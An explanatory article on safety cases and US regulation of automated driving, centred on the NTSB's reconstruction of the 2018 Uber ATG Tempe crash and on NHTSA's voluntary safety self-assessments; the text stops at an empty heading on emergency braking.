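# Safety arguments for automated driving after the Uber ATG and Cruise crashes

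## Automated driving systems, safety cases and the bodies that oversee them

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the whole task of driving on a sustained basis: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the road and responding to events. This is in substance the definition in ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which the engineering body SAE International also publishes as J3016. The taxonomy has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), and the term ADS applies from Level 3 upwards. A Level 3 system can prompt a person to take over. A Level 4 system must handle its own failures but operates only within stated driving conditions, and a Level 5 system has no such restriction. A level describes the role the designers intended for the system, not how well it performs,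 so calling a vehicle "Level 4" is not evidence that it is safe.

How a developer could supply such evidence became a practical question in the United States largely because of two crashes. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG) developed automated vehicles for the ride-hailing company. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, one of its test vehicles struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The vehicle was under computer control, with an employee behind the wheel. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of one of these taxis, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over.

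### From sensor to brake

An ADS converts sensor readings into steering and braking through a chain of steps, each using the output of the one before. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, gives one of the most detailed public descriptions of such a chain in its report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

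Uber's vehicle had a lidar on its roof, which measured distance by timing reflected laser pulses and had a range of over 100 metres. It also had eight radars, with a range of up to 180 metres in a narrow beam, and eleven cameras. Software combined the readings to detect objects and classify each one as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist, or "other" if it could not identify the object. Tracking software linked successive observations of the same object and calculated its heading and speed.

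The software then predicted each object's path. It generated several possible trajectories from the object's past locations and a "goal" typical of its class and position. For a vehicle in a travel lane, for instance, the goal was generally to continue along that lane. The software gave objects in the class "other" no goal and treated them as stationary.

The planner started from a route that Uber had mapped in advance and changed speed or course when a predicted trajectory crossed the vehicle's. The brakes carried out the plan, but Uber capped automated braking at 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), although the local police calculated that the vehicle could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road.

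Developers usually train the middle of this chain on data. Neural networks trained on large collections of recorded and labelled driving handle detection and classification, and often path prediction. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that Cruise's prediction of pedestrian movement relied on machine learning. Engineers have traditionally written planning rules and brake control by hand, though some companies now train the planner as well. Nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like or how she will walk for a trained network, so a reviewer has no complete written rule to check the network against and has to reason from how it behaves in tests.

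Errors in one component also affect the components that depend on it. If the classifier labels a person as a bicycle, the predictor may project a path along the lane. The planner then finds no conflict and does not brake, even though every sensor is working and has a clear view of the person.

### Operating conditions, human backup and the minimal risk condition

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an ADS is meant to drive. Uber's ODD in Tempe covered mapped routes on urban and rural roads, excluding highways, at up to 45 mph, in any light and in most weather short of heavy rain or snow. The software would not engage away from a mapped route, but the person in the vehicle had to judge the weather. An ODD reduces what the developer has to prove, because the safety claim covers only those conditions, but it does little to limit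 what other people do within them. For example, someone crossing a mapped road at night, well away from any crosswalk, was within Uber's ODD.

During testing, a safety operator sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and takes over when the ADS fails. Developers test unfinished systems on public roads expecting them to fail sometimes, so the NTSB concluded that the danger depends on the layers of protection around the system. In Uber's tests, the operator was the main layer of protection in an emergency.

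A driverless taxi has no driver on board. Its company instead has remote assistance staff, who advise or direct the vehicle over a data link without continuously driving it. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of new rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), distinguishes the remote assistant, who may supply information or a revised goal, from the remote driver, who steers and brakes in real time. The difference matters in a fast-moving emergency, because an assistant who learns of a problem after the vehicle has acted can only deal with the result.

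When an ADS cannot or should not continue a trip, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, such a stop need not carry the lowest risk available, and that J3016 excludes safety from its scope. In a 2022 essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that J3016 also lets the condition vary with the type of failure, so almost any stop a damaged ADS can manage may qualify.

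Smith's example is a vehicle that loses critical sensors when it hits a deer. It stops in a live traffic lane because the ADS can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. He would compare the stop this ADS can attain with the stop one should expect of an otherwise sound vehicle in that place, which is the shoulder, and count the shortfall as a failure of the ADS. He argues that without a minimum standard of this kind, the definition of Level 4 becomes circular, because any system that reliably stops has reached its own minimal risk condition. Smith was worried about vehicles that stop in a poor place, whereas Cruise's vehicle had already stopped and did further harm by moving again to reach a better place.

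### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has a top claim, smaller claims that support it, evidence for each smaller claim, and the reasoning that connects them. The California DMV draft adds that the evidence should cover several kinds of safety, including cybersecurity and the safety of artificial intelligence and day-to-day operations. Uber ATG, Aurora and Waymo have published frameworks for building safety cases.

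Suppose a developer claims that "the vehicle yields to pedestrians". This claim is too broad to test, so the developer supports it with two narrower claims.

- **The ADS recognises pedestrians early enough to stop.** At 45 mph a vehicle covers about 20 metres a second. If it brakes at a steady 7 metres per second squared it needs some 29 metres to stop, plus 10 metres for every half second that passes before the brakes bite. With half a second of delay, then, the software must recognise a pedestrian at least 39 metres away. The evidence would be measured recognition distances, by day and by night, for people in dark clothing and people partly hidden, from recorded drives and from trials with dummies on a closed track.
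- **The ADS gives way to any pedestrian it has recognised who is about to cross.** Here the evidence might be a few thousand staged and simulated crossings, with a count of how often the vehicle slowed or stopped in time.

The argument is that a vehicle yields to pedestrians if it recognises them in time and gives way to those it recognises. Suppose, however, that every staged crossing took place at a crosswalk, and that the prediction software does not expect people to cross anywhere else. This is a defeater, a fact or possibility that, if true, breaks a step in the argument. The measurements remain correct, but they no longer support the claim that the vehicle gives way to the people it recognises, because the tests never covered a person who steps out between junctions. The software might recognise that person at 80 metres and still predict that she will stay out of the lane. Uber's system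 had a weakness of this kind in 2018.

More crosswalk tests would not help. The developer could change the prediction software and test it on midblock crossings, or narrow the claim to roads that pedestrians cannot enter. It could also keep a safety operator aboard and argue that the operator will catch what the software misses, but that argument has its own defeaters, starting with the possibility that the operator is not watching the road.

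The method depends heavily on somebody thinking of the defeater. A possibility that nobody lists can break the argument as thoroughly as one on the list, and the people who compile the list usually work for the company that wants the argument to succeed. A related lesson Koopman draws from the Cruise crash is that developers' own sense of which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

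### Component failure and functional insufficiency

Two international standards cover different hazards of an ADS. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic component malfunctions, such as when a lidar unit loses power, a processor crashes, or code departs from its specification. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards from functional insufficiency, where the system's design or learned ability falls short even though no part has failed. For example, ISO 21448 applies if a classifier mislabels a person pushing a bicycle because its training data included few examples.

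Engineers guard against component failure with spare parts and self-checks, so that a second computer takes over if the first one fails. Such backups don't reduce an insufficiency, because a second computer running the same trained network would mislabel the same pedestrian. Developers instead have to find the situations that the system handles badly, and then either improve the system or keep it out of them.

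Both crashes look like cases of insufficiency rather than malfunction. According to the NTSB, Uber's ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The technical analysis that Cruise commissioned also identified no hardware or software failure, and Koopman takes this as a reason to look beyond implementation defects. Both findings have limits, because Uber's system could report only the failures it was able to detect, and Cruise paid for the analysis of its own crash. The distinction between malfunction and insufficiency can also be unclear. Koopman reports that a mapping error helped to set the Cruise vehicle moving again, and whether a wrong map is a malfunction or a design shortcoming depends on what the specification required of the map. He argues that map errors are inevitable and that the rest of the system has to withstand them.

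### Who oversees what

In the United States, the federal government has traditionally regulated vehicles, while the states have regulated drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal motor vehicle safety standards, but it does not approve models before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply, and NHTSA can then enforce the standards, investigate defects and order recalls.

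Such a regulatory system works only for what its standards cover. When the NTSB reported in November 2019, NHTSA had no required standard for automated driving systems and had proposed no procedure for testing them. Uber's test vehicle, a production Volvo, met every applicable federal standard both before and after Uber installed its own driving system. Compliance was therefore not evidence that the driving system could recognise a pedestrian.

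The NTSB is a separate body that investigates accidents, determines their probable cause and makes recommendations, which recipients may decline to follow. It does not assign blame, and the law bars its reports from use as evidence in civil suits for damages. Its influence comes from the quality of its investigations and their publication.

State motor vehicle and transport departments license drivers and regulate the use of public roads. The NTSB observed that this division works poorly for test vehicles, since it may be unclear whether the computer or the person is in control. The states have responded unevenly, and in June 2019, 21 of them had no rules on ADS testing. Arizona had a few, but it did not require an application from companies that kept a person in the vehicle, and Uber did not submit one.

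California requires separate DMV permits for testing with a safety operator, testing without one, and deployment, meaning use by the public. Rules adopted on 28 April 2026 require a manufacturer to move through those stages in order, complete 50,000 miles of testing at each testing phase for light vehicles, and prepare a safety case, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that the department can grant a deployment permit only if the manufacturer's testing satisfies it that the ADS poses no "unreasonable risk", and adds that the rules leave the department substantial discretion over whether to grant a permit.

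A company that wants to charge passengers in California also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses commercial passenger transport. The CPUC and the DMV decide separately. In August 2023, the CPUC gave Cruise a further approval. A week later, a Cruise taxi collided with a fire truck and the taxi's passenger was injured. Koopman recounts that the DMV then asked the company to scale back its operations.

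## Voluntary safety self-assessments, 2016 to today

California now requires manufacturers to prepare a safety case. The nearest federal counterpart, the Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA), is much less demanding. It is a public report in which a developer describes its approach to safety. NHTSA encourages developers to publish one but does not require it, and it neither evaluates nor approves the reports.

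### From the 2016 policy to the 12 elements

NHTSA first proposed safety self-assessments in September 2016, in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. According to the NTSB, the agency planned a process for asking developers to submit them. It expected submission to be voluntary at first and said it might make the reports mandatory later.

On 12 September 2017, NHTSA replaced that policy with new guidance, Automated Driving Systems 2.0, which kept the self-assessment. The 2016 plan had developers report to the agency, but NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template* describes a recommendation that they explain to the public how they are addressing safety.

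The guidance named 12 safety elements for a report to cover. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice about renewing the agency's permission to collect the reports, estimates how long a developer would spend on each.

| Element | Subject | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | How the developer finds and controls hazards | 30 |
| Operational design domain | The conditions in which the ADS is meant to drive | 25 |
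| Object and event detection and response | How the ADS notices and reacts to what is around it | 45 |
| Fallback (minimal risk condition) | What the vehicle does when the ADS cannot continue | 90 |
| Validation methods | Simulation, track tests and road tests | 90 |
| Human-machine interface | How the vehicle communicates with people | 25 |
| Vehicle cybersecurity | Protection against hacking | 25 |
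| Crashworthiness | Protection of occupants in a crash | 25 |
| Postcrash ADS behaviour | What the ADS does after a collision | 25 |
| Data recording | What the vehicle stores, especially about crashes | 90 |
| Consumer education and training | What users and staff need to know | 45 |
| Federal, state and local laws | How the ADS complies with the law | 85 |

The total is 600 hours, about 15 weeks of work for one person, which is plausible for a summary but very little for a full safety argument.

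Two of the elements, fallback and postcrash behaviour, overlapped in the Cruise crash, when the taxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over just after a collision. NHTSA had named both topics six years earlier, but a developer could have written about pulling over under fallback and contacting the emergency services under postcrash behaviour without asking whether a vehicle should pull over when it has just hit someone.

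### What the guidance did not supply

Developers did not have to file a report or follow the guidance. Those that filed received no federal approval, and NHTSA published no evaluation of the reports. The guidance contained no method for judging whether a developer's process was adequate. It encouraged companies to create a process for each element but, as the NTSB complained, gave them little specific information on how to meet the goals or check that they had met them.

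The NTSB gives the example of monitoring safety operators, which falls under the human-machine interface. NHTSA encouraged developers "to consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to monitor driver engagement. A company that considered monitoring and decided against it would have followed the guidance.

The template did little to narrow the choice. It gave an example for one element, crashworthiness, to show the kind of summary information NHTSA had in mind. Department of Transportation officials described the template as "flexible – not prescriptive" in a June 2019 presentation, which is on the website of NIST, the federal standards institute. A third federal policy, in October 2018, extended the guidance to other transport agencies and left these limits in place.

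A VSSA is therefore a much weaker document than a safety case. A developer can claim in a VSSA, without giving evidence, that its vehicle yields to pedestrians, but in a safety case it would have to support the claim with evidence that a reviewer could challenge.

### Who filed, and what the reports contained

Developers were slow to publish self-assessments. When Consumer Watchdog's *Companies' Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments* appeared, only Waymo had published one. John Simpson, who ran the advocacy group's technology project, said Waymo's document "reads more like a marketing brochure" than a detailed assessment, though he gave the company credit for publishing anything.

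Uber ATG had no VSSA on file when its vehicle killed the pedestrian in Tempe, six months after NHTSA issued the guidance. The NTSB found that the company also had no corporate safety plan at the time. Uber ATG published a VSSA describing Uber's safety plan for its automated vehicles on 2 November 2018, more than seven months after the crash and about seven weeks before it resumed testing on public roads.

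By the time the NTSB reported in November 2019, 16 manufacturers and developers had submitted a VSSA, while 62 had received permits to test in California. This suggests that about a quarter of developers had filed, but the comparison is rough because the permits cover only one state and some of the companies that filed may not have tested there. The list in the June 2019 presentation also has 16 entries, two of which are Mercedes-Benz reports on different systems.

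The NTSB found that the reports varied considerably in detail and in the topics they discussed. It blamed their voluntary nature, the cursory guidance and the lack of any assessment. It did not publish scores for the 16 reports against the 12 elements, so its finding does not show which elements developers tended to neglect.

Other published comparisons of the reports' contents appear to be few and informal. Traffic Technology Today, a trade publication, compared the first three, from Waymo, Ford and Cruise's parent company, General Motors. It found that the companies were taking a very similar path, each testing a Level 4 vehicle confined to part of a city for which it had a detailed 3D map. This finding concerns the companies' business plans more than their safety evidence. The Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank, judged in *New Automated Vehicle Safety Self-Assessment from BMW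 Reveals AV Technology Progress* that the reports had generally grown fuller over time and that BMW's was among the most thorough up to then. Neither comparison tested whether a company's practice matched its description.

### The NTSB's two recommendations

In a letter to NHTSA dated 11 December 2019, the NTSB (2019) made two recommendations intended to turn the VSSA into an effective check on testing. In H-19-47, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from anyone who is testing, or intends to test, a developmental ADS on public roads. In H-19-48, it asked NHTSA to evaluate those reports continually and determine whether the plans include appropriate safeguards, such as adequate monitoring of the safety operator.

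NHTSA (2020) declined both recommendations on 6 March 2020. It wrote that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information from a safety perspective. Until there was one, it considered voluntary disclosure the "best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety, and did not think a requirement appropriate. It promised to reconsider the recommendations once there was greater understanding and consensus.

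In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his Senate testimony as NTSB chairman, Sumwalt (2019) had already acknowledged that a "vision test" for an ADS would be hard to devise. But his conclusion was the opposite of NHTSA's. He argued that if no single measure exists, somebody has to look at all the relevant safety elements together.

NHTSA's objection seems stronger for a finished product than for a test programme. An agreed measure of perception might take years to develop, but H-19-48 concerns safeguards for testing. A reviewer can find out whether a company monitors its operators, and what it does when one looks away, without any measure of how well the software recognises pedestrians. In its Tempe report, the NTSB similarly accepted that standards for production systems would be complex but considered a framework for testing attainable.

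NHTSA had asked the NTSB to classify its response to both recommendations as acceptable. The NTSB refused, and its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) lists both as "Open—Unacceptable Response". Both were still on NHTSA's list of open recommendations in June 2026.

### Filing in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed count of filings comes from NHTSA's 2025 notice. In October 2024 the agency combined its VSSA index with California's list of permit holders and the companies that had submitted ADS crash reports, then removed companies no longer operating in the United States. Of the remaining 59, 27 had published a VSSA or at least pointed to a web page. NHTSA knew of no company that had updated its full report, although two had added an appendix on matters outside the guidance.

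The notice dates only two reports to 2018 and 2019 combined and gives no year for six, which is hard to reconcile with the 16 that were public by June 2019. Company closures explain part of the gap. The table may also give the dates of the documents that were linked in 2024. If so, some developers had replaced their reports without NHTSA counting this as an update. The statement that nobody has updated a VSSA is best read as meaning that NHTSA knew of no updates.

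NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2021), a paperwork filing named after the guidance, lowered the agency's estimate from 60 reports a year to 20. NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2025) lowered it to four, the average for the previous three years.

The scheme is still running, and NHTSA's permission to collect the reports lasts until 30 April 2028. In August 2026, NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* index listed 26 companies, but it gives no dates, so it doesn't show how many of them filed in 2025 or 2026. NHTSA had also removed nine links that no longer worked, including the one to Uber's report. The index is not a complete archive, because the joint Mercedes-Benz and Bosch report, which was public in 2019, is missing from both the current and the removed entries.

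When NHTSA asked for comments on the renewal in October 2024, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, supported continued collection but called a simple extension "insufficient" and repeated the two recommendations. NHTSA replied that the renewal did not cover changes to the 2017 guidance. According to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), a legal briefing, NHTSA announced in July 2026 that it would update the guidance and invite comments on subjects including remote assistance and what vehicles should do after a crash.

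### The arguments for and against voluntary reports

NHTSA defends the VSSA mainly on grounds of openness, saying that it lets developers explain their approach without giving away proprietary technology and lets the public read about vehicles that share its roads. NHTSA adds that states use the reports when considering permits and briefing police and other first responders. Although they criticize the reports, the NTSB and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, both supported the renewal.

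Pennsylvania's experience partly supports the claim about states. Companies seeking a testing permit there could submit either a VSSA or a risk plan in the state's own format, and two chose the VSSA. But the NTSB also reports that the state asked all six applicants for more documents or clarification before approving any of them. The VSSA gave officials a useful starting point for further questions, which an ordinary reader of NHTSA's index cannot ask.

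The other main argument is flexibility. A rule written while the technology is young may lock in the wrong measure, and companies will then work to it. The NTSB itself describes this kind of criticism of California's requirement for annual reports on how often an ADS disengages or its operator takes over. A developer could lower its count by letting the ADS keep driving in riskier situations, while a more cautious competitor would report more disengagements and look worse.

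Auto Innovators (2025), the carmakers' US trade association, asked NHTSA to define which outside assessors and what body of evidence would be acceptable under AV STEP, a voluntary review programme. NHTSA withdrew the programme in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

These are good reasons for not prescribing a single test but weaker reasons for having no review, because an agency can let developers choose their methods and still require them to explain and defend the choice. The lack of consensus that NHTSA cited in 2020 has also lasted for years. The 2026 regulatory agenda published by OMB, the White House budget office, still includes a planned NHTSA rulemaking to seek public comment on how to assess the safety performance of an ADS.

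One objection to voluntary reports is that each developer decides whether to file, what to include and when to revise. One of NHTSA's stated purposes for the reports is to build public trust, and a company with an embarrassing weakness has little reason to describe it. The IIHS objected that NHTSA does not ask developers how they will share the data outsiders would need to check their safety claims. It wanted each VSSA to state where the company would publish its crash data and how much driving the data covers. NHTSA replied that this, too, was outside the scope of the renewal.

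An accurate report can also mislead. Before the Tempe crash, Uber could truthfully have written that its test vehicles had cameras facing the operator. A reader could not have learned from this that Uber rarely used the cameras to check what operators were doing, as the NTSB later found.

A duty to file would not solve this problem by itself. In its 2021 comments, the NTSB describes an automated shuttle that had a minor crash in Las Vegas on its first day of service. The operating company had to file a declaration with NHTSA to import the vehicle, which had no steering wheel. In the declaration, the company stated that trained attendants would always be on board and placed where they could take control. Investigators found that the attendant could not easily reach the manual controller, which made it harder for him to intervene before the crash. Under H-19-47 alone, NHTSA would receive more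 compulsory filings like this one. The evaluation in H-19-48 would catch a mismatch between a filing and the actual arrangement in the vehicle only if the reviewers also looked at how the company ran its tests.

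## The Tempe crash, March 2018: how the vehicle failed to predict a pedestrian's path

When an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Uber had published no safety self-assessment, and outsiders knew little about how its software predicted where people would go. The NTSB supplied much of the missing detail in 2019, after its investigators built a timeline from a playback of the vehicle's sensor data that Uber provided.

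The vehicle, a Volvo, was heading north on Mill Avenue just before 10 p.m., in the right-hand of two through lanes. The road was dry and had street lighting. Herzberg was walking east from the central median, pushing a bicycle at her left side. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet farther north. To reach the Volvo's lane, she had to cross the start of two left-turn lanes and then the left through lane.

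### The last 5.6 seconds

The timeline lists only changes, so each classification and prediction holds until the next row.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (by radar) | None; not on the Volvo's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (by lidar, as are all later rows) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane |
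| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the left lane and static |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly on the Volvo's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane, fully on its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane, fully on its path |

The Volvo had slowed slightly by 1.5 seconds before impact because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg.

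At 1.5 seconds before impact, the ADS treated the pedestrian as a stationary object and planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds, that plan no longer worked. She was about 22 metres ahead, and the Volvo needed about 27 metres to stop at Uber's braking limit. Uber had designed the system to delay emergency braking for another second, and the operator, who had been looking down at her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

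The ADS tracked Herzberg from about 107 metres away until the impact, but for most of that time it predicted that she would stay out of the Volvo's lane. Early press accounts suggested that the software had detected her and dismissed her. Fortune (2018) relayed a report that Uber executives thought the system too inclined to dismiss objects in its path. These accounts were partly right, because the software did ignore certain objects unless they were already in the vehicle's path.

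### Why the predictions were wrong

Herzberg's past positions should have made her sideways movement obvious, but whenever her classification changed, the software stopped using the positions recorded under the old label and treated her as a new object. It could not calculate her speed or direction from a single position. At 4.2 seconds before impact, lidar had been detecting her for a full second, but her classification changed from "other" to "vehicle". With no earlier positions to use, the software predicted that she would stay where she was.

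Once the software had kept the same label for a moment, it again had a short tracking history, which it combined with the goal for that class. For bicycles and vehicles, the goal was normally to continue along the lane. A tenth of a second after classifying the pedestrian as a bicycle, the software therefore predicted that she would travel up the left lane, parallel to the Volvo.

Because the software treated objects in the class "other" as stationary, it counted them as possible obstacles only if they were directly on the vehicle's path, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation.

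The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and it might not have predicted her path even if it had. It did not assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the street. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured velocity, but only while it continued to classify the person as a pedestrian.

Commentators disagree about how much the missing crossing goal mattered. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", which Fortune (2019) and other outlets quoted. In *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality*, Brad Templeton (2019), who writes about automated vehicles, argues that the missing goal played no role, because a rule for pedestrians could not affect someone whom the software never labelled as one. He considers the real technical error to be discarding the tracking history, because classification errors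 happen all the time and tracking is supposed to make up for them.

As Templeton says, the pedestrian rule never came into play, but the lost tracking history explains only part of the timeline. The label "bicycle" lasted about a second, from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. During that time the software accumulated a history of the object moving sideways but kept predicting that it would travel along the left lane. The lane goal probably outweighed the measured motion, although the NTSB cautions that its table omits many factors used in the prediction. The label "other" also lasted a second, from 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, and the software predicted throughout that the object would remain static.

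The software therefore needed to keep the history, but that alone might not have been enough. It also needed to allow that any object, whatever its label, might cross the road between junctions.

### What the past positions would have shown

A simple calculation shows how much the discarded positions could have revealed. Herzberg was about 3 metres from the median kerb when radar first detected her. At 3.9 seconds before impact she had just entered the left through lane, and the Volvo hit her in the right lane. Based on the NTSB's lane widths, the left lane began about 6 metres from the median kerb and the right lane about 10.2 metres. A steady walk straight across at 1.7 metres per second fits all of these points and would put her at the following positions at one-second intervals.

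| Seconds before impact | Label | Metres from median kerb | Metres from the Volvo's lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Other | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| 3.2 | Vehicle or other | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| 2.2 | Bicycle | 8.8 | 1.4 |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | 10.5 | Inside it |

She moves 1.7 metres closer to the far side in every row, whatever the label. Her positions at 5.2 and 4.2 seconds are enough to predict the collision. At 4.2 seconds the Volvo was about 80 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second, so it would reach her line of travel in about 4 seconds. By then she would have walked another 6.8 metres and be 12.2 metres from the kerb, in the middle of the Volvo's lane. The Volvo needed only about 29 metres to stop once its brakes were fully on.

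A longer tracking history reduces the effect of measurement errors on a speed estimate. Suppose the pedestrian was walking across the road at 1.7 metres per second and each measured position could be wrong by 0.3 metres. Two positions measured one second apart would put her sideways speed between 1.1 and 2.3 metres per second, so she would clearly be crossing. In a tenth of a second, she would walk only 17 centimetres, and the same errors could give any speed from 4.3 metres per second backwards to 7.7 forwards, a range too wide to show even which way she was moving. Uber's software started her history again each time it changed her label, so its estimates repeatedly became this unreliable.

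### Labels that change

In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Driscoll (2019) asked why developers of automated vehicles are so preoccupied with classification. He suggested that two classes might be enough for now, one for things that are dangerous to hit and one for things that are not, such as snow or plastic bags. He was replying to Peter Ladkin, who had pointed out that the constant resets ruled out any simple rule for avoiding whatever was on a collision course.

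Labels help a vehicle tell a person waiting at the kerb from a signpost when neither has any motion to extrapolate. The vehicle should allow for the person stepping out, but it need not do so for the signpost. Uber's design had a flaw, however, because a wrong label could override good evidence about motion.

Wrong and changing labels are common enough that developers have to plan for them. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (2021) gives examples of pedestrians whose label changes to "car" from one frame to the next. In one example, from a Lyft dataset, the pedestrian was less than 10 metres from the vehicle, waiting to cross.

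More recent work has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) reports a classifier that correctly labelled 47 of 48 tracked objects for most of their time in view. The exception was a cyclist who was riding straight towards the lidar and so had a narrow outline like a pedestrian's. Labels could still change within a track while an object's estimated size was growing, and the paper suggests favouring the most probable class over the whole track. This would steady the label, but the predictor would still need the object's motion in case that class was wrong.

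Another response to an unstable label is to slow down. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022) argues that Uber's vehicle had no adequate mechanism for handling uncertainty, and that on a road without other cars it could probably have slowed safely while it resolved the uncertainty. The Volvo had the opportunity to slow, since the label alternated for more than a second while Herzberg was still outside its lane. A vehicle that slowed for every doubtful label would brake often and sometimes in heavy traffic, so whether slowing is a good remedy depends on how common such labels are and what is behind the vehicle.

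### Whether Uber could have foreseen the case

Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash. The operator and her colleagues told NTSB investigators that they "routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians" while the ADS was driving. The NTSB writes "occasionally" elsewhere in its report, so the frequency is uncertain, but Uber knew about the hazard. NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* lists jaywalkers among the situations that Uber trained its operators to handle. Trainees practised on a closed course with motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians.

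The median at the crash site had a decorative brick layout that looked like a footpath, but signs there told people to use the crosswalk. The city's records showed no pedestrian injuries on that stretch in ten years, but Templeton reports that 71% of the collisions with pedestrians in Arizona happened away from intersections.

The NTSB concluded that anyone testing in a city should anticipate people crossing midblock, and that Uber had not adequately managed the risk. Ladkin thought that a decent hazard identification process would have caught both the gap in the categories and the loss of tracking history. In safety-case terms, midblock crossing was a defeater that Uber's own training staff could have listed.

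The 50,000 trips were weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because trips on which a pedestrian waited or an operator braked would have ended without a crash even if the software had predicted the person's path wrongly. Most people who cross a fast road look first and wait for cars to pass. Herzberg did not look towards the Volvo until about a second before the impact, possibly because of the drugs that tests found in her blood.

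### Uber's changes and its rerun of the crash

By the time Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it had made two changes to prediction. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it could assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. Uber had also removed the one-second delay in emergency braking.

When NTSB investigators asked what difference the changes would have made in Tempe, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. Uber reported that the new version detected Herzberg and classified her as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross into the Volvo's path and started to brake more than 4 seconds before that impact, which according to Uber would have prevented the crash.

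This is useful evidence because a developer that claims to have fixed a fault should at least be able to show that the new software handles the event that exposed it. A failure here would have refuted the claim. The result also suggests that the Volvo's sensors had collected enough information in time. The original software had detected Herzberg earlier than 4.5 seconds before impact, so the improvement was in how the new software used the data.

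The rerun is much weaker evidence of how the software would handle other pedestrians. Uber's engineers had six months after the crash to work on the software, and they knew how it should have responded. If they used the crash data to train or adjust the new version, that could partly explain its success. A stronger test would use crossings the developers had not seen, with people walking at other speeds and angles, in other clothing, and pushing other things.

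Volvo simulated its own factory-fitted emergency braking in 20 versions of the event, varying Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle. The braking avoided a collision in 17 of them. However, Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the simulation did not account for the difficulty of recognising her.

Uber's result also doesn't show which change made the difference. The September version included changes besides those to prediction and braking. More importantly, it classified Herzberg correctly, so the rerun may have done little to test whether the software could handle a wrong label. Uber could have tested that directly by forcing the label to alternate as it had in March and checking whether the software still predicted a crossing.

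Rerunning recorded data is also limited once the new software acts differently from the original. If the Volvo brakes 4 seconds before the original impact, the later recordings show the road from farther ahead than the car would have been. A simulator has to generate the missing views and assume how the pedestrian would have behaved. That assumption matters little for whether the Volvo could have stopped, because it had so much room, but in a closer encounter it could determine whether the simulation shows a collision.

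A successful rerun does not show how often the new software brakes for people who are not going to cross. Uber told the NTSB that its changes had not increased false alarms, but it based this on driving a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The Tempe vehicle had been travelling at almost 45 mph.

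## Suppressed emergency braking and the cost of false alarms

Uber built the one-second delay into its emergency braking because it feared its unfinished software would otherwise brake hard for hazards that did not exist. Later recalls at other companies suggest this fear was reasonable, but the delay left the operator as the only protection when there was least time to act.

### The emergency rule

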